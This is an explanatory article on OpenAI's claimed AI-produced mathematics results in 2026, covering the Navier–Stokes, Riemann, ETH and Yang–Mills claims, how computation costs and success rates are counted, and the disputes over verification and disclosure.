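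- What did people contribute, and how much computation did the failures use as well as the successes?
- Can anyone outside the company repeat the run?

### August: ten results for $2,000

OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* on 1 August 2026. The ten results came from "an internal version of Astra", which the company had not yet released. OpenAI wrote that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing open problem, so only some are complete answers.

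The first known non-sofic group fully answers the question of whether every group is sofic, because one exception is enough. A group describes a set of symmetries, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) explains that a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it. Every group that anyone had previously examined was sofic. The result on the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix, is only a partial answer. OpenAI's proof shows that a formula for the permanent must have size at least of order $n^4/\log n$, but specialists expect the true size to grow faster than any polynomial.

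OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten, with no `sorry` in them. SiliconANGLE pointed out that mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements match the open problems, and that none of the ten had been peer reviewed. Thomas Bloom called the results "big news" and ranked them above the unit distance counterexample.

Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had worked on one of the ten problems himself. It concerns games in which two cooperating players share a quantum system but cannot talk to each other. The problem is to determine how fast their chance of winning $n$ rounds at once shrinks as $n$ grows, if they cannot be sure of winning one round. Yuen had proved in 2016 that it falls at least as fast as some power of $1/n$, and OpenAI's proof shows that it falls exponentially. For $n=100$, that could be the difference between 1 in 100 and $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. In *On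 OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because of the Lean version, but says he needs time to digest it. The proof starts from his 2016 paper and adds techniques that overcome the limits of his strategy. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier, and it made little progress.

#### What the $2,000 covers

OpenAI says that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model. Willison (2026), in a blog post, took this to be the cost of each problem, but he also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Astra's own prices turned out to be about twice Sol's, so the same tokens would now cost about $4,000. OpenAI's estimate also leaves out the cost of formalisation and of writing the manuscripts, which people did with the model's help.

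Failed attempts can add a great deal to the total cost. In Epoch's later test on Erdős problems, Astra's two successes together cost $465, but the whole run cost about $37,000.

In early September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) attributes the August results to it. The public version may differ from the internal one, but it makes a fair rerun possible. Astra's training data ends in June 2026 or earlier, so if it runs without web access, it has no access to the August proofs.

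In independent tests on other problems, Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten lemmas and settled two of Bloom's 68 conjectures. A model that tries enough problems can therefore produce ten breakthroughs even if it settles only 3% of a list that somebody else chose.

### September: what OpenAI proved about fluids

The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one solves the problem. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. Statements C and D say that some smooth flow under some smooth force breaks down. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern a fluid that repeats periodically. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D.

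Suppose the velocity of the fluid is $u$, its pressure is $p$ and its viscosity is $\nu$. The force $f$ has to satisfy

$$f = \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u + \nabla p - \nu\,\Delta u.$$

One can write down any incompressible flow, even one that breaks down, and use this equation to calculate the force that would produce it. Usually that force breaks down too, and the example proves nothing. The hard part is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the terms on the right cancel well enough to keep $f$ smooth.

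According to The Brighter Side's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the fluid in OpenAI's construction starts at rest, and the force sets up a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. The central region shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy can stay finite. For example, a core of width $r$ with speed about $1/r$ has a volume of about $r^3$, so its energy is about $(1/r)^2 \cdot r^3 = r$, which goes to zero as the speed goes to infinity.

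OpenAI has not shown that a flow can break down without an external force, so Statement A, which covers only unforced flows, could still be true. The claim "AI solved Navier–Stokes" is correct under the official rules, but many people would take it to mean that AI had settled the unforced case.

OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two do not follow the same argument everywhere. The company says it won't claim the prize. In mid-September the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, still listed only the Poincaré conjecture as solved. In November, *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, described the other six prize problems as still considered unsolved.

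#### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI says its agents reached the solution about 88 hours after it launched the first one. Roughly 10,000 agents were working at once. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Few universities could afford to repeat the run even if they had the model.

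We know more about the number of attempts here than in August. OpenAI ran its model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, so Navier–Stokes was one success out of roughly ten targets. People chose those targets after hearing rumours, and the dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge is about whether the model benefited from anything beyond those rumours.

### 6 October: 372 families of results

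OpenAI began training the same model on 28 August, according to its post *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and by 21 September it was claiming to have solved more than 100 problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on GitHub. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

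The manuscripts form 372 families, and OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. Dividing one number by the other gives 9%, but this isn't a success rate in the ordinary sense, for several reasons:

- A family is a group of related papers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that it can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so it may answer more than one of the 4,000 problems.
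- OpenAI published only what it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model may have solved other problems that the company left out, which would make 9% too low.
- Some of the results are partial. Counting them as solutions makes 9% too high, and so does counting proofs that turn out to be wrong.
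- OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. A different selection could have given a very different figure.

A stricter count includes only results with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times (2026) reported 127 such results, or 3% of 4,000. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives about 42% of the main results, or roughly 156. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, which probably explains why the two counts differ.

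The computation figure should likewise include the failed attempts. If they also took three hours each, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for every family it published. The failures may well have taken longer, since a model can stop once it has a proof.

#### Full solutions and partial ones

The table compares some of the best-known claims with what a full solution would need. International Business Times stressed that mathematicians had not yet confirmed these claims.

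| Problem | What a full solution needs | What OpenAI claims |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Every zero that matters has real part 1/2 | None has a real part above 7/8 |
| Hodge conjecture | A proof for a very broad class of geometric shapes | A proof for one special class, CM abelian varieties |
| Matrix multiplication | The smallest possible exponent, which may be 2 | An exponent of at most 2.25, where the record was about 2.37 |
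| Unique Games Conjecture | A proof or a disproof | A proof |
| Free group factor problem | Whether free groups with different numbers of generators give the same operator algebra | An answer |

A partial result can matter more than many full solutions. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal".

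#### The strip without zeros

The Riemann zeta function connects the whole numbers to the primes. For $s$ greater than 1,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p\text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}},$$

because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers $s$ and study where it equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all its zeros have a real part between 0 and 1.

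These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread. Each zero adds a wave to the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to $x$. The height of the wave grows like $x^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the real part of the zero, so a zero with $\beta$ close to 1 would make the error almost as large as the count itself.

Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region next to the line $\beta=1$ that gets thinner higher up. They could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to that line, so they could not bound the error by $x^\theta$ for any $\theta$ below 1. OpenAI claims that no zeros have $\beta$ above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about $\beta=1/2$, none would have $\beta$ below 1/8 either.

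About $5\times10^{77}$ primes are smaller than $10^{80}$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the new result limits the error in estimating that count to about $10^{70}$, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about $10^{40}$.

This result is weak evidence about what the model does by itself. Free Press Journal reports that it did not come from OpenAI's usual procedure and that people edited the paper to make it easier to read. A stronger result may also have superseded it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which, if correct, rules out any zeros with $\beta$ above 1/2.

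#### Corrections

On 7 October, one day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. According to Techno-Science, it also revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct arguments or clarify conditions. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the removed manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs.

Seventeen out of 722 is 2.4%, but this is not a reliable error rate, because hardly anyone could have read many of the papers in a day, and some run to more than 100 pages. Thezvi argues that mathematicians are keen to find mistakes and would have found many more by now if the proofs were unreliable. That argument is reasonable for the famous results, which attract readers, but it hardly applies to an obscure paper that no specialist has opened. OSVerify had already found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints that the company's own reviewers had passed.

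### 26 October: three releases

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI published the mathematics result for anyone to explain, published the computer science result while asking a group of experts to write explanations, and left the physics result for another group to release.

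#### Waves and needles

The mathematical result is a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture. A wave can focus, as light does behind a lens, and become very tall at one moment. Roughly, the conjecture is that such peaks cannot last, so the wave is much smoother on average over time than at its worst moment.

The local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero area or volume, but the Kakeya conjecture says it must still have full dimension. The two are connected because a wave can be built from narrow beams, each of which follows a thin tube through space and time. If tubes in many directions could overlap heavily, the beams would reinforce each other for longer than local smoothing allows.

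Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians had proved the Kakeya conjecture only for up to three dimensions, while OpenAI claims a proof for any number of dimensions. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the 6 October collection already included a claimed proof in four dimensions.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three switches. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster methods exist, but according to ETH every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c>0$. Hundreds of papers assume ETH to show that other problems are hard.

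Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, compares OpenAI's manuscript with its Lean proof. Both describe an algorithm that counts all the satisfying settings. Apart from less important factors, the two bounds on its running time are

$$\text{manuscript: } 2^{O\left(\frac{n\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}, \qquad \text{Lean: } 2^{O\left(\frac{n(\log\log n)^2}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}.$$

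Both exponents eventually become smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$, so either bound would refute ETH. But the public notes on the Lean proof don't describe the sharper bound as verified, so readers can't rely on Lean for the manuscript's exact running time.

A refutation wouldn't make hard puzzles easy in practice. Suppose the hidden constant in the Lean bound is 1 and the logarithms are natural. The exponent for a million switches is then about 1.86 million, so the bound is worse than trying every setting. The bound does not become permanently better than $2^n$ until $n$ has about 2,400 digits.

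Engadget reports that OpenAI asked a group including the computer scientists who proposed ETH to examine the result. Popular AI reported on 27 October that independent review was still under way, and no public verdict was known in early December. Until there is one, the claim depends on the Lean proof and on whether its definitions describe ordinary 3-SAT.

#### Yang–Mills existence

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces inside atoms. In *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*, Douglas (2004) quotes the official task, which is to prove that the quantum version of the theory "exists and has a mass gap". Existence means the theory makes sense as exact mathematics. A mass gap means its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

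One way to construct the theory is to replace space and time with a grid, where all the calculations are well defined, and then make the grid finer and finer. The hard part is showing that the results approach a limit. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban made progress by repeatedly averaging over small blocks of the grid and controlling the error at each step. The lecture notes *Constructive QFT and formal mathematics* (2024) still list his work from about 1989 as the best result.

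OpenAI claims to have proved existence but not the mass gap. It says that its model wrote the proof on 9 September and that the formalisation took until 16 October. It gave the material to a committee of five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The other members are Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint, its members had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the existence part of the problem. They published the code but not the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". Their verdict therefore supports the theorem but provides little evidence about the written argument.

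Edward Witten, who wrote the official problem description with Jaffe, told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone". It builds on Balaban's techniques, and Witten thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof of it is "pretty far off". On his account, the model adapted existing techniques on an enormous scale to complete a long and very complicated programme that a person had begun.

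Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes that the result counts as half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes a passage in which Jaffe and Witten exclude "weak-existence (compactness)" unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. A compactness argument shows that some selection of terms from a sequence approaches a limit, without identifying the limit. For example, the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on stay between −1 and 1, so some selection of them must approach a limit, but the odd-numbered terms tend to 1 and the even-numbered terms to −1. Similarly, finer and finer grids might lead to more than one theory, or to one whose particles never interact.

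Woit says that OpenAI has proved only this weak kind of existence. The committee, which includes one of the two people who wrote the exclusion, reached a more favourable conclusion. They disagree about what the official problem requires, so Lean can't settle the matter. "A formally verified existence theorem without a mass gap" is a safer description than "half of a Millennium Prize problem".

OpenAI also announced that its model had proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and of "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". These claims are much weaker. By 26 November the committee had released the full text and its assessments. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the assessments of these two parts "highly incomplete" and objects that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs.

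### The argument over disclosure

Before the October releases, nine mathematicians had formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they decided to set up an independent, unpaid group instead. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group asked AI companies to publish promptly, give details of the model, prompts and computation, and not turn results into marketing. The group advises on how to release results and has not endorsed the proofs.

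OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published the 6 October papers, the number of problems and the average computation, but Engadget reports that it withheld the prompts and the computation for each problem. One line of a prompt has become public, but outsiders would need the full text to repeat a run.

The Yang–Mills text caused a sharper dispute. The committee argued that it had a responsibility to check an unexpected claim before distributing it. But OpenAI had already announced the claim, so newspapers could repeat it for about a month before specialists could read the proof. Woit reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the advisory group called for the text's immediate release. OpenAI could also have delayed the announcement until the committee had checked the proof.

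Publishing the work openly isn't enough to let outsiders judge a result either. Woit describes a separate effort on Yang–Mills theory by Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, who post their work openly. They say they have an existence proof in four dimensions, but it is tens of thousands of pages long and has not been checked.

#### Google and Anthropic

Google answered more of the questions about its work with AlphaProof Nexus than OpenAI did about its releases. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported how many problems they tried and a rough cost per success, and they proved the same nine Erdős statements with a simple loop around a public model. Their results are less impressive than OpenAI's, but outsiders know what the researchers tried and can test much of it.

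The best-known results with Claude come from single announcements that don't report failures. Anyone can verify the Jacobian counterexample by hand. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs the same scrutiny as OpenAI's results, starting with whether the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic was more open about using Claude Mythos Preview to search for weaknesses in cryptography. Willison reports that it spent $100,000 on tokens and quotes one of its prompts.

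### How far ahead is the unreleased model?

Many people took the October results as proof that OpenAI's internal model is far beyond anything the public tests have measured. According to one ranking Thezvi cites, the release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. He also reports a ranking that somebody got by asking GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, which is no substitute for the judgement of specialists.

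FrontierMath Erdős provides better evidence. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures before the October release, so OpenAI couldn't have picked them to suit its results. The release settled some of the conjectures that Astra had repeatedly failed to settle. Unless the new model had vastly more computation, it is considerably better than Astra at this kind of problem.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is more cautious about how OpenAI obtained its results. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland told the magazine that people should "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until others have the model and can replicate the results.

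His objection is justified, although it doesn't affect whether the theorems are true. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and a company runs ten agents on it separately. The probability that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The company could truthfully say that the published proof came from one prompt to one agent, even though a user who tried once would have only a 10% chance of success. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but its published figures don't rule it out.

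It is also unclear how many of the problems needed the new model. Thezvi quotes a user called Sauers, who says agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved some of them. If others confirm this, part of the new model's apparent lead comes from posing thousands of problems that nobody had given to a public model.

#### What a repeat would require

OpenAI says it is working to release the model but has given no date. A successor to GPT-6 Astra was in use by 30 November, though it isn't clear how it compares with the model behind the October results. Rerunning the published problems will be a fair test only if the released version has not trained on the published proofs and cannot look them up. The 4,000 problems would be more informative than the 372 families, because the 4,000 include the failures.

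Outsiders can sometimes test a model before its public release, as Epoch did with Astra. OpenAI could allow the same for its current model, ideally on unpublished lemmas.

Anyone with a lemma to prove can use the October papers without access to the model. They are worth searching before paying for a run, since they may contain the lemma or a stronger theorem. If they do, the next steps are to check for a Lean proof, read the formal statement, and look at the list of corrections. OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, so a citation should name the version.
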